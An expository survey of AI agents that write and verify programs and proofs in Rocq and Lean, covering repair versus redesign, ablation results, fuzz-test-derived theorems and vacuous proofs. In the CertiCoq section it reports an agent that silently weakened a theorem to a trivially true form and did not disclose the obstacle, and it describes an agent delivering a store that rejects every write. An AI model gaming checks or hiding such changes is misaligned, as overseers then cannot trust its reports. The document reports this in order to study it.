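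Fixed rules for interpreting errors can make this worse. The IDS agent that advises on stuck proofs has instructions to treat "Cannot unify" as a sign of mismatched types. That is often right, but in this example both sides have the same type and only their order is wrong.

The location in a message can also mislead, because it marks where the proof failed, which may not be where the mistake is. In the running-maximum program from the comparison of early and late checking, Rocq would report a mismatch where the agent tries to use the induction hypothesis. The fix is to state a more general lemma before the induction, but the message includes nothing about that earlier step. Zhou and colleagues let their agent rewrite the whole proof after an error partly because the mistake may be an early choice of induction.

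Some systems add their own guidance when a failure recurs. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a Lean agent whose software detects when a proof state has come up before. From the second occurrence on, it tells the model not to try the same tactic or lemma again. The model can still choose between a different local repair and a rewrite of the entire proof, and the prompt includes a warning that a repeated error does not show that the whole strategy is impossible.

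## When to repair a proof and when to change the design

Even a detailed error message doesn't show how far back the mistake lies. Suppose an agent is proving that a replicated store always shows clients their own writes. Ann has made three writes, and the proof is stuck on the goal "this replica has applied Ann's third write". At least four different faults could leave that goal open:

- *The tactic*: the hypotheses imply the goal, but the agent used a command that can't derive it, perhaps because a definition needs expanding first. The fix is one line.
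- *A helper lemma*: the proof uses a lemma which says that applying a write raises the writer's count by one. The lemma should also say that everyone else's count stays the same. The agent has to restate it and prove it again.
- *The invariant*: the replica's count for Ann is three, and replicas apply each client's writes in order, so the third write must have arrived. But the invariant, the statement that should hold in every reachable state, doesn't mention the order. The agent has to strengthen it and show again that every operation preserves it.
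- *The data layout*: the replica stores only the total number of writes it has applied. Three writes by Ann then look the same as three by Bob, and no proof exists. The agent needs a new type of state, which invalidates most of the code and proof.

An agent discards sound work if it changes the design too early, and it can use up its whole budget on a hopeless design if it only ever changes tactics. IDS relies on the time since the proof last made progress, a cruder signal than a counterexample, because it doesn't search for counterexamples.

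### The coordinator, the proposer and the reloader

A program called the *coordinator* runs several agents in parallel to write code and proof. It checks on them at regular intervals and measures progress by the number of open holes. Agarwal and colleagues added the coordinator because an agent can report a local error but can't reliably recognise that its whole strategy has failed.

After 10 checks in a row without progress, the coordinator calls the *proposer*, a single session with a language model that receives the file, the lines around each admitted lemma and the latest error. The proposer isn't allowed to edit the file, so it writes a page of advice. For each goal it can't close, its instructions require it to give the exact statement of the missing helper lemma and a sequence of tactics to try. If a proof is longer than 30 lines, the proposer should suggest a way to divide it.

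If the stall lasts for 20 checks, the coordinator calls the *reloader*, which replaces the design. The reloader reads a log of every design tried and why each one failed. It then writes a blueprint for a new one, with record types, function signatures, an invariant and a list of lemmas. The blueprint must also define how each state of the implementation corresponds to a state of the specification. A fresh agent starts work on the new design. If progress stops again, the coordinator calls the reloader at 40 checks, at 60 and so on. Each new session also reads the blueprints from the earlier ones.

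Calling the proposer before the reloader makes sense because the signal is weak. An agent halfway through one long, sound proof closes no holes for a while, so the coordinator may misclassify it as stuck. An unnecessary call to the proposer uses one model session and leaves the work intact, but an unnecessary call to the reloader can lose hours of work. The coordinator therefore calls the reloader only after the proposer's advice has had ten checks to take effect.

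When earlier attempts failed on the main refinement proof, the correspondence between the two kinds of state may have been wrong, or it may have been fine and a lemma missing. The reloader's instructions give only the first explanation. They also require the reloader to avoid every failure in the log, which stops IDS from repeatedly trying small variations of the same idea but makes it unlikely to return to a sound design that it abandoned too early.

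### Removing one kind of help

Agarwal and colleagues ran IDS without the proposer and then without the reloader. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded on each store specification.

| Specification | Full IDS | Without the proposer | Without the reloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monotonic writes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both of these | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monotonic reads | 3 | 0 | 1 |
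| Causal consistency | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled causal consistency | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar's causal consistency | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 21 runs | 20 | 5 | 8 |

On the three causal specifications, the full system succeeded in eight of nine runs, and neither reduced system succeeded in any. If the two kinds of help were interchangeable, either one alone should have led to at least a few successes. It seems that no amount of advice about lemmas can make up for a poor layout, while a good layout still needs a proof with dozens of lemmas, and the agent can get stuck on any of them.

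Redesign mattered less on the easier problems. Read-your-writes succeeded every time without the reloader, presumably because an early layout was good enough. On VERINA's small Lean tasks, the number solved fell from 176 to 167 without the reloader and to 150 without the proposer. Short functions allow few designs, but their proofs can still need additional lemmas.

The experiment doesn't test the thresholds of 10 and 20 checks. A coordinator that waited twice as long, or called the reloader first, might have done better or worse. The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent could take over the coordinator's job if it had the log of failed designs and permission to start again.

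### The Chapar proof

IDS's work on Chapar's causal-consistency specification is the clearest example of a redesign. The hardest part of such a proof concerns message delivery between replicas. When a replica accepts an update from another replica, it must already have every update that the new one depends on, directly or indirectly.

IDS first kept each replica's state as one large object, much as the specification does. The delivery lemma then had to cover all messages in transit at all replicas at once. The agent couldn't find a way to split the lemma, and the search stalled.

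The next design gave each key its own table entry, which records the value, the client that wrote it, a clock value for that client's write, and a vector of dependencies. In the earlier example, Ann stores a photo and Bob stores a comment after seeing it. Bob's entry would name Bob as the sender, and its vector would record that the comment depends on Ann's first write. A replica doesn't accept the comment until it has received that write.

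This layout allowed IDS to split the delivery lemma into three families of smaller lemmas, about single messages, single table entries and single replicas' clocks. The argument for table entries, in simplified form, is that when the comment arrives, only the comment's entry changes, because an update to one key doesn't affect the others. Everything the photo depends on had already arrived, and clocks never run backwards, so the old fact about the photo is still true. The comment's entry is new, but the replica checked its dependencies before accepting it.

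The finished file has 3,037 lines and 79 lemmas. Of the lemmas, 39 are basic facts about clocks and the per-key tables, and only 7 show directly that the store preserves causal order. The rest cover the store's individual operations, the states it can reach and how executions proceed.

Agarwal and colleagues give two accounts of where the new layout came from. In one appendix they credit the proposer, which they say revised the design after the reloader had abandoned the old one. In another they credit the reloader. Repair and redesign may therefore be less distinct in practice than the two roles suggest, and the ablations may not separate them cleanly.

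Nobody showed that the first layout was impossible to verify. Chapar's developers verified two stores with other layouts, one based on vector clocks and one on a list of all delivered messages. The per-key table was a layout for which this agent could finish the proof within its budget. That justifies the redesign in hindsight, but when the coordinator called the reloader, the only evidence for a redesign was that the hole count had stopped improving.

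The work took 10 hours and $148, compared with 9 to 12 months of expert work on the published proof. Agarwal and colleagues call this roughly 200 times faster, which is about right for a year of 40-hour weeks. However, the experts had a harder task. Chapar appeared in 2016, so IDS started with a finished specification that was known to be provable, and the published proofs may have been in the underlying model's training data. The other causal specifications were new, which avoids some of this problem, and IDS took 10 or 11 hours on each of those too.

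IDS solved monotonic reads with a smaller redesign. It began with the specification's layout, a function from keys to values, and stalled. It then switched to a flat list with one entry per key-client pair, in which writes overwrite entries in place. The proof for a write now had four cases, depending on whether an existing entry's key and client each match those of the new write.

### Speed as a second reason to redesign

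A design can also be provable but slow. The coordinator therefore translates candidates into OCaml, runs them on a cluster of five machines and passes the measurements to the agent that suggests new strategies. It sets a target for each specification based on a published store. If a candidate misses its target, the coordinator calls the reloader at the next opportunity, as it would for a stalled proof.

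For monotonic writes, the first design that IDS could verify stored its data in a balanced tree. IDS stopped at that design when it had no speed measurements, but when it had them, the agent compared the tree with a plain list and chose the list. The list handled 152,000 operations per second on the cluster when 60 per cent of them were writes. Agarwal and colleagues report an average gain of 1.42 times across the six specifications with a reference store.

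Choosing a list over a tree suited the benchmark, which used only 50 keys. Searching a tree takes far fewer steps when there are many keys. In a similar comparison for monotonic reads, with equal numbers of reads and writes, the list took 10.8 microseconds per read and 16.8 per write, while the tree took 11.4 and 21.1. The tree's writes were slower because it has to rebalance itself. With a million keys, the tree would almost certainly be faster. IDS had optimised the store for its benchmark, so someone with a different workload would need to change the benchmark.

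Optimizing for speed can't weaken the proof, because the measurements only affect which designs IDS tries and which verified store it returns. A causal store that answered every read without waiting for earlier updates would do very well in a benchmark. But it would sometimes show the comment without the photo, so the refinement proof would fail and IDS would never return it. Each new design needs its own complete proof of the same theorem. If a faster design can't be proved correct, IDS still has the slower one it verified earlier and loses only the time spent on the attempt.

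This protection covers only what the specification requires. For example, the seven specifications don't require a store to recover from a crash, so a design could gain speed by making recovery harder and still pass.

The Chapar store's per-key layout splits the delivery lemma. It also uses 39.6 bytes for each write sent between machines, compared with 44.8 for Chapar's vector-clock version. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that each extra byte added about 18 microseconds per write, which accounts for almost all the difference in speed.

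### Leaving the decision to the model

Some provers let the model choose what to do after a failure. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRocq, an agent that can either try a tactic or first query Rocq for more information. It works on lemmas that a verification tool generates from C programs. The program and the statement to prove are fixed, so the agent can change its proof but not the design.

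One of these lemmas states that if a whole number `i1` is between −9 and 10 and its square is at least 100, then `i1` is 10. Every negative value in the range has too small a square. For the other values, the agent needed the fact that if `i1` is not negative and 10 × 10 ≤ `i1` × `i1`, then 10 ≤ `i1`. It asked Rocq to list all known facts of the form "one product is at most another", found a suitable lemma in the library and finished the proof. The agent made 59 attempts at tactics, 48 of which failed, and took just over two and a half minutes. A Rocq user with a year's experience took 20 minutes and proved two lemmas of this kind by hand.

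A tactic can fail because the agent lacks a fact, and rewording it is then useless. In AutoRocq, the model revises its tactic after a single error, but if errors persist, the software makes it search for more information. Tu and colleagues used a sample of 70 lemmas to test how many errors to allow before forcing a search. AutoRocq proved 31 with a limit of three errors, 26 with one and 27 with five. These differences are small, but the search itself clearly matters, since the agent proved only 21 lemmas without it. With GPT-4.1, AutoRocq proved 198 of 641 lemmas from a verification competition, about 11 per cent more than the best earlier tool that Tu and colleagues tested.

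ProofCoder, the Rocq agent that found the missing case i1 = i from its proof state, has no such rule. The model can read any earlier proof state, look up definitions, or edit the proof from any line onwards. An edit discards everything after the chosen line, so the model chooses each time whether to replace the last tactic or half the proof. It writes a short diagnosis before each action to guide this choice.

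Afonso and colleagues compared the two agents on 280 lemmas, 200 from the same competition and 80 from a project that verifies parts of the Linux kernel. Both agents used GPT-6 Sol. ProofCoder raised the success rate from 47 to 60 per cent at about half the cost. They also tested several restricted versions:

| Agent | Competition lemmas proved (of 200) | Linux lemmas proved (of 80) | Average cost per lemma (competition, Linux) |
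|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | 94 | 38 | $0.18, $0.39 |
| ProofCoder, writing whole proofs | 120 | 48 | $0.08, $0.18 |
| The same, starting afresh after every failure | 81 | 24 | $0.19, $0.40 |
| ProofCoder, writing one tactic at a time | 119 | 46 | $0.09, $0.29 |
| The same, without written diagnoses | 115 | 40 | $0.21, $0.67 |

Starting over after each failure did by far the most damage. Most failed proofs contain a lot of work worth keeping, and if it is thrown away, it has to be redone. In more than half of the proofs that only ProofCoder completed, AutoRocq had tried the same key steps, but then got stuck on local repairs and finally discarded the proof.

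The diagnoses affected effort more than success. Without them, the version that writes one tactic at a time went back to an earlier line four to seven times as often. With diagnoses, it did so an average of 0.45 times per competition lemma and 1.39 times per Linux lemma. Without them, the averages were 2.4 and 5.8, and they rose to 3.05 and 7.6 when the agent could go back only with a separate rollback command like AutoRocq's.

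The agent also went back to different places. When ProofCoder revised a competition proof, it typically discarded about two thirds of it. Without diagnoses it typically discarded 43 per cent, and with the rollback command about 90. Small repairs can therefore be as wasteful as restarts if the mistake lies further back. In successful competition proofs, 89 per cent of ProofCoder's revisions survived to the end, compared with 65 per cent without diagnoses. (The last revision in a proof always survives, which favours an agent that makes few of them.)

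A capable model can evidently decide for itself how much of a proof to rewrite. It's less clear that it would abandon a data layout at the right time. ProofCoder never had to make that choice, and Codex and Claude Code kept the specification's layout in the IDS experiments even when they got stuck. But those experiments used older models, and the agents saw no history of failed designs. A fairer test would give a current model the reloader's log, let it redesign at any point, and compare its results with those from the coordinator's fixed schedule.

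### Keeping the branches that work

Proofs often divide into branches, and a failure in one needn't affect the others. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a Rocq prover based on this observation. The prover prompts a model for a whole proof and runs it in what the paper calls fail-safe mode. When a tactic fails, the prover replaces the rest of that branch with a hole and continues with the next branch. It keeps the branches that work and prompts the model to prove each remaining hole as a new theorem. If the new proof is also only partly right, the process repeats.

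One theorem that Cobblestone worked on is about graphs stored as a table from each point to its set of neighbours. It says that if `i` is a neighbour of `j`, the table contains a set for `j` that includes `i`. The model proposed the obvious set, the neighbours of `j`. The two remaining goals were to prove that this set is the one in the table and that `i` belongs to it. The model's proofs of both were wrong, but its choice of set was right. Cobblestone kept the choice and handed the second goal to CoqHammer, a tool that passes goals to automatic solvers. CoqHammer couldn't prove the first goal until the model had supplied some preliminary steps.

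Using GPT-4, Cobblestone proved 48 of 100 theorems from older Coq projects and 38 of 100 from a graph-colouring project that began after the model's training data ended. A simpler method, which kept everything before the first error and regenerated the rest, proved 31 and 21. Kasibatla and colleagues also tested Cobblestone without CoqHammer, and it proved only 25 and 16 theorems, no better than asking the model for 20 whole proofs and checking each one. CoqHammer alone proved 30 and 27. Running the two separately and counting a theorem as proved if either succeeded gave 38 and 30. Cobblestone's lead of 10 and 8 theorems over those totals comes from using them together, because the model cuts the problem into pieces small enough for CoqHammer to prove.

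Dividing a proof works only if the division is sound. If the model had proposed the wrong set in the graph example, the goals would have been false, and Cobblestone would have used its remaining calls trying to prove them. Cobblestone reduces this risk by asking for four different proofs at each stage and moving on to the next if one can't be completed. This resembles the reloader's job on a small scale, but Cobblestone keeps no record of why an earlier division failed.

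### Finding the missing lemma in the program

IDS's proposer suggests missing lemmas only after the agent is stuck, using the file and the open goals. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, built LemmaNet by adding a step to AutoRocq that looks for useful lemmas in the program's source code before the proof begins.

The main example is a function in the Linux kernel that converts hexadecimal text to binary. A pointer moves forward by two characters on each pass through a loop, and the task is to prove that it never ends up before its starting position. This is obvious from the source code, but the verification tool turns it into a statement with dozens of hypotheses about memory addresses and overflow, which make the simple idea hard to find.

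LemmaNet has a model read the source code, write its own short version of the tool's statement and prove that version. The short version might misrepresent the program, so it serves only as a guide. The model then compares the two statements and proposes lemmas to connect them. Here it found two useful ones. The first is that moving a pointer forward within a block of memory keeps it at or after any earlier position in that block. The second is that two addresses the tool can compare must lie in the same block. With both lemmas, the proof of the tool's statement is short.

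A lemma written in advance may not quite fit the proof. In a proof about the Linux scheduler, LemmaNet tried to use a general lemma about readable memory, and Rocq rejected the step. The model then wrote and proved a narrower lemma, that adding zero to a readable address leaves it readable, and this completed the proof.

With GPT-5.2, LemmaNet proved 364 of 941 statements from C programs and AutoRocq proved 287. LemmaNet proved 78 statements that none of the three tools it was compared with could prove, and 69 of those proofs used at least one of LemmaNet's helper lemmas.

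But helper lemmas can also prevent an agent from finding a proof. AutoRocq proved 25 statements that LemmaNet did not. In 12 of these cases, LemmaNet's new lemmas clashed with existing definitions and Rocq couldn't load them. In 7, LemmaNet's agent spent too long adapting and proving new lemmas, while AutoRocq found a suitable one in the library. In the other 6, the extra material led LemmaNet's agent to a different strategy, and it gave up early.

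Lemmas written without an understanding of the program were worse than none. When Zhao and colleagues switched off LemmaNet's search for lemmas before the proof, LemmaNet still proved 328 statements. When they kept the search but based it only on the tool's statement, without analyzing the source code, it proved 301.

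## Proving and changing programs that already exist

Anyone who wants to verify software already in use must work with programs written by others, as LemmaNet did. They can't choose the code to suit the proof, a restriction that cut IDS from 20 successful runs to 4. But in October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published proofs about open-source libraries that had been in use for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

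### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The project took its specifications from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that accepts a string of bytes and passes it to a library, such as an image decoder. A tool called a fuzzer runs the test repeatedly on random or slightly altered bytes and records every crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for many open-source projects, and all 123 libraries come from there.

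A fuzz test doesn't need a description of the correct output, because a crash is wrong whatever the library is for. To turn the test into a theorem, one replaces "the inputs that the fuzzer tried" with "all inputs up to a certain size":

for every byte string *b* shorter than 64 MB, the program run on *b* exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved normal exit for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. A normal exit is one without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error, such as a write beyond the end of an array.

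No fuzzer can try more than a tiny fraction of the byte strings shorter than 64 MB. A proof covers all of them by treating *b* as an unknown and following the program through its instructions. Each loop needs an invariant, such as "the reading position is never past the end of the input". The size limit makes some of these invariants much easier to prove. If the input could have any length, a long enough input would overflow the counter that holds its length, and the theorem would be false for a reason that hardly matters in practice.

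Even so, the proofs are enormous. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. One program of 18,000 instructions has about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Keles (2026) mentions a total of a billion lines in passing in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

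### Why the proofs are about compiled code

Claude's proofs are about the RISC-V machine instructions that a compiler produced. A proof about the C source would show only that the program is safe if the compiler translates it faithfully, and it is hard to define what that means for C. For example, a programmer might guard against overflow of a signed integer `x` by testing whether `x + 100 < x`, which should be true only if the sum has wrapped round. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the test. The running program then lacks a safety check that appears in the source, and a proof about the instructions can't rely on it.

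Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for a similar project and adds another reason, which is that a method that works on instructions applies to any programming language or compiler, and to hand-optimised machine code.

The drawback is that compiled code has lost most of what makes a program readable. Variables have become registers and memory addresses, and loops have become jumps. The proof has to recover that structure, which is partly why it is so long. The proof also applies only to one sequence of instructions. A new version of the compiler may produce different instructions, and then somebody has to repair or regenerate the proof.

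The first step, building a formal model of the processor, is fairly simple for RISC-V because its basic instruction set is small. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which Leip describes as notably harder to model. His team nevertheless published a proof in the same month that covers the whole run of one x86 program under Linux. He believes it is the first of its kind. For now, a user who compiles one of the 123 libraries for an x86 machine benefits from any bug fixes, but the theorem applies only to the RISC-V code.

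### How a stuck proof leads to a bug

Consider a made-up parser that reads a length *n* from one byte of the input and then copies the next *n* bytes into a buffer with room for 16. The copying loop writes to position *i* of the buffer, counting from 0. To show that the write is safe, the agent has to prove

- the goal `i < 16`
- from the hypotheses `i < n` and `n ≤ 255`

The hypotheses aren't enough to prove the goal because they allow *n* = 17, which makes the last write go to position 16, just outside the buffer. So the agent constructs an input with a length byte of 17 followed by 17 more bytes, and runs the fuzz test on it with a tool that detects out-of-bounds writes. If the tool reports one, the bug is real. The agent then patches the parser to reject any length above 16. This adds `n ≤ 16` as a hypothesis in the branch that does the copying, so the goal follows and the proof can continue.

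A fuzzer would find this bug within seconds. But if the parser reached the copying loop only when eight other bytes had one particular value, purely random inputs at 100,000 runs per second would take nearly six million years, on average, to get there. Real fuzzers do much better because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and build on them, but some conditions still block them. In a proof, "these eight bytes have the required value" is just another hypothesis, so the agent reaches the faulty write however rare the input is.

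This is probably how Claude found so many bugs in libraries that OSS-Fuzz had already tested. OpenNET reports hundreds of them, with fixes that Claude prepared. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

An open goal in these proofs can also mean, as it did for IDS, that the program is correct but the proof needs a stronger invariant. Perhaps an earlier part of the library already rejects long names, and the proof's invariant doesn't include that fact. Fuzz tests make it easier to tell a bug from a missing invariant here than in a replicated store, since the agent can run the test on a suspicious input, and a crash confirms the bug. If the agent can't find an input that causes a crash, it still doesn't know whether there is a bug, and has to keep looking for the missing invariant.

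A patch can satisfy a no-crash theorem and still reject valid files along with dangerous ones. For example, a parser that immediately rejects every input never crashes, but it is useless. The library's ordinary tests and its maintainers have to catch such patches.

The theorems also cover only the 239 entry points, not other uses of the libraries, and they hold in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They do not, in general, imply that the output is correct. The theorem is stronger when the fuzz test contains assertions, because a failed assertion counts as a failure. For example, fuzz tests for compression libraries often compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original input.

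The project also went beyond crashes at least once. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib's data format. This proof concerns what the code computes, and nobody designed that old C code for verification. But RFC 1950 is a short standard that describes the header and checksum around the compressed data and refers to another standard for the compression method.

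### A late proof for a compiler

The Anthropic project proved a simple property of a large amount of code. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a proof of a much harder property for one part of a compiler and records how much help the agent needed.

The compiler is CertiCoq, which translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its steps puts a program into *administrative normal form*, or ANF, where every intermediate result has a name. The expression `f (g x)` becomes "let r₁ be `g x`, let r₂ be `f r₁`, return r₂". This step was already implemented but had no complete correctness proof. Paraskevopoulou had begun one by hand and set it aside because it was complex and time was short.

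CertiCoq also has an alternative to this step, the continuation-passing style (CPS) transformation, which gives every function an extra argument representing the rest of the computation. Human experts had spent several months proving the CPS transformation correct, and their 5,294-line proof was the template. Paraskevopoulou gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, the entire repository and asked it to apply a similar technique to ANF.

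The agent first tried to finish the abandoned proof, about 1,200 lines long, but kept repeating similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again and follow the structure of the CPS proof. It stated the theorem in a form too weak to use. In the example, the translation of `g x` is followed by more code, which calls `f`. A fact about the translation of `g x` is useful only if it holds whatever code comes next. The agent had left out that condition, and added it after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.

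The main theorem has thirteen cases. The agent sketched them all with holes, filled the holes inside the cases, and left the helper lemmas until last. This order worked well, but the last two holes in the main proof contained a false assumption that certain variables always have different names. The agent had to add a separate case for when the names are the same. Rocq had accepted the file despite the false assumption, just as other provers had accepted files with false lemmas.

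Paraskevopoulou supplied a few of the mathematical ideas. One problem arose with data such as the pair `(x, x)`, whose two components have the same name in the translated program. She told the agent to abandon what it was doing and investigate whether components with the same name must have the same value. Most of her prompts were much simpler. In many she chose the next lemma, and some were just "Carry on please."

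| | CPS proof (people) | ANF proof (agent with guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Rocq | 5,294 | 7,783 |
| Time | several months | about 96 hours, 62.6 of them active |
| Human prompts | – | 114 |
| Runs of Rocq or the build | – | 872 |

The times in the table aren't a fair measure of the labour saved. The months of work on the CPS proof included inventing the technique that the agent reused, and Paraskevopoulou supervised the agent between other tasks without recording her hours. The agent was also handicapped because it could edit and compile files but couldn't inspect the proof state interactively. She describes the resulting repairs as slow and often circular.

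The agent had the most trouble with the part that looked easiest, a correspondence between two descriptions of the translation that closely resembled its counterpart in the CPS proof. The agent copied that proof and worked through the type errors one at a time instead of adapting it. After 132 compilations, Paraskevopoulou corrected two tactics by hand, the only proof text she wrote. Her prompt may have contributed to the problem, since it asked for "a similar file".

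### A theorem that the existing definitions made false

The finished ANF proof covers only programs that terminate. The CPS proof also shows that a program that runs forever still does so after translation, but the agent could not prove this for ANF.

The usual argument uses *fuel*, a number that goes down by one with each step of a program. If the fuel runs out, the program stops with the result "out of time". A program runs forever if it runs out of fuel no matter how much it starts with. So it is enough to show that whenever the original program runs out with some amount of fuel, the translated program also runs out when it starts with that amount or some larger one.

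That is false for ANF, because the translation can make a program take fewer steps. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original language, two to look up the variables and one for the application. The translated version takes two. With two units of fuel, the original runs out and the translation finishes.

When the agent first encountered this difficulty, it did not report it. Instead, it removed the words "at least as much" from the theorem and supplied a fuel of zero. Every program runs out immediately with no fuel, so the weakened statement was trivially true and the proof succeeded. The change was discovered when the top-level theorem needed the original statement. When Paraskevopoulou later asked about the obstacle, the agent explained it correctly and produced a counterexample, but couldn't find a way around it.

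She expects that adjusting how the two languages count steps would fix the problem. CakeML, another verified compiler, inserts instructions that only use up fuel. Both remedies change definitions that the proof had taken as given. The translation may still be correct, but the argument doesn't work with the original definitions, and more effort on the proof alone would not have helped.

### Changing code while the theorem stays the same

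Once a program has a proof, the theorem can also serve as a check on later changes. Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents a suitable example called lean-zip. A general-purpose AI converted zlib from C to Lean, passed the test suite with the result, and then proved this theorem:

for any data smaller than 1 GiB and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original

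The theorem doesn't specify how the compressor works, so an agent can rewrite the compressor and use Lean to check whether the same statement still holds. Zlib saves space by replacing repeated text with references to earlier text. For example, the string `abcabcabc` can become `abc` followed by "go back 3 characters and copy 6". Most of the skill in writing a fast compressor is in finding good repetitions quickly, but the decompressor works however they were found, as long as each reference points to text that matches what it replaced.

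A proof can be divided the same way. One lemma is that decompression restores the original from any list of correct references. Another is that the compressor produces only correct references. If an agent replaces the search with a faster one, it has to re-prove only the second lemma.

Suppose the faster search compares short fingerprints of the text instead of the text itself. Two different strings can have the same fingerprint, and then the compressor would refer to the wrong text and corrupt the file. Ordinary tests could easily miss this if such collisions are rare. In the proof, the agent would have to show that two strings are equal from only the hypothesis that their fingerprints are equal. It could then make the compressor compare the actual characters before each reference. With that check in place, the search can use any shortcut, because a bad guess may waste time or space but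 can't make the output incorrect.

The theorem does not require the output to be smaller than the input. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged satisfy it at every compression level. An agent told to make the code faster, with only this theorem as a constraint, could produce such a pair, so someone also has to measure the size of the output. The theorem also allows the two functions to use a format that no other program can read, though the test suite guards against this.

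The blogger at kirancodes.me later had a Claude agent attack lean-zip for a weekend with a fuzzer and several memory-error detectors. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found two bugs. According to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), both were outside what the proofs cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's C++ runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The C code Lean generated from the verified program had no out-of-bounds reads.

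Lean-zip's theorem covers decompression only for data that its own compressor produced, so it doesn't apply to damaged or malicious files. The theorems from fuzz tests cover every input of the permitted size but guarantee only that the program doesn't crash, so a library that reads untrusted files needs both kinds of theorem.

### Repairs that fit into a finished design

Proving afterwards looks much better in these cases than it did in the IDS ablation, and much of the difference comes from the programs. A library that millions of people have used for years is mostly right, so a modest theorem about it is usually true or nearly true. The ANF step followed a known method, and a close counterpart already had a finished proof. IDS was trying to prove a demanding theorem about a design that an agent had just invented, and often it couldn't verify the design.

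The agents in the Anthropic project could also change the code, which the ablated version of IDS could not. When a proof failed because of a bug, Claude patched the library and continued with the patched version. Proof and code then influence each other, as in interleaved checking, but the loop starts from a complete program. The 239 finished theorems show that starting verification after the program is written does not in itself prevent agents from proving properties of this kind. They don't show how often the approach worked, because the count isn't a success rate.

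This kind of patching depends on the repair being small. Adding a missing bounds check takes a line or two and leaves the rest of the library unchanged. The Chapar store needed a new layout for all its data, which made most of the earlier code and proof useless. If the 123 libraries had to satisfy specifications as demanding as causal consistency, some would presumably need changes that large too.

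Work on the Linux kernel by the company Runtime Verification lies somewhere in between. The team rewrites C code in Rust, translates the Rust into Lean and proves properties of the result. Its test case is CVE-2024-53104, a known vulnerability in the driver for USB cameras. The driver went through a camera's description twice, first to count the entries and reserve memory for them, then to store them. The second pass stored a type of entry that the first had not counted, so it could write past the end of the reserved memory.

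The team has a machine-checked proof of the core of the fix, but the full theorem still depends on four unproved lemmas about how the parser's position in the raw bytes relates to the structure of the description. The translation doesn't turn loops into ordinary recursive functions, so plain induction doesn't apply to them. The team had to develop one principle for reasoning about what a loop computes and another for showing that it ends. Rewriting the code had removed the need to reason about C, but the new version was still not in the form that best suited the proof.

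## What a completed proof leaves for people to check

Once Rocq or Lean has accepted a proof without holes, someone still has to decide whether to use the program. The proof helps because the kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so a reviewer can rely on the theorem even if the model that proved it was careless or tried to hide a flaw. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) makes the same point about AI-written proofs for cryptographic code: the Lean kernel checks every proof, so AI output "cannot compromise soundness".

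The IDS store for causal consistency shows roughly how much reading this saves. Its specification has 248 lines. The implementation and proof have 3,807 lines and 121 lemmas, more than half of which are about details such as updating and looking up entries. A reviewer who trusts the kernel can read only the specification, which is about a fifteenth as long as the implementation and proof. In an ordinary code review, the reviewer would have to read the whole implementation and think through the orders in which messages might arrive.

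But the reviewer has to check more than those 248 lines. For the same specification, an IDS agent once delivered a store that rejected every write, with a complete proof that Rocq accepted.

### A valid proof about a useless store

Agarwal and colleagues found this store when they ran IDS without its final audit. The store's write guard, which decides whether to accept a write, always returned false. The proof was still valid, because refinement only rules out behaviour that the abstract store couldn't produce. A store that never accepts a write never stores Ann's photo or Bob's comment, so Carol can't see the comment without the photo. Every read returns the initial value, as it would in a correct store that nobody had written to yet.

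This is a *vacuous proof*, a valid proof of a statement that holds trivially and so says nothing useful about the program. An agent can arrive at one in several ways. A refinement proof normally uses a relation R, which links each state c of the implementation to the states a of the specification that it can stand for. The proof has to establish two conditions:

- *Start*: R holds between the two starting states.
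- *Step*: if R(c, a) holds and the implementation can go from c to c′, then the specification can go from a to some a′ with the same observable result, and R(c′, a′) holds.

Induction on the number of steps shows that anything a client can observe in the implementation could also happen in the specification. Suppose an agent defines R so that it holds for no pair of states. The step condition is then automatically true, because there are no pairs to check. If the agent's theorem contains only the step condition, it proves nothing about the program. Adding the start condition rules out this definition, because it requires R to hold for at least one pair.

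The start condition doesn't rule out the store that refuses writes. R can be sensible there, and the starting states match. The store takes very few kinds of step, but every step it does take has a counterpart in the specification.

This kind of refinement restricts what a program may do but doesn't require it to do anything. Computer scientists call such a requirement a *safety* property. A *liveness* property requires something to happen eventually. For example, "the store eventually accepts every write" would rule out the useless store. Proving it takes more work and requires assumptions about the network, because a replica can't accept a request that never reaches it.

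A much easier addition would be to show that in at least one run, one client writes a value and another client later reads it. One successful test establishes this. Keles observes that verification concerns all inputs, whereas testing concerns the existence of some input, usually one that triggers a bug. A vacuous refinement proof covers all runs but doesn't show that any useful run exists, so tests complement it well. However, a store that accepted only the first write and refused the rest would pass this single test, so the tests need to resemble normal use.

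### The audit in IDS

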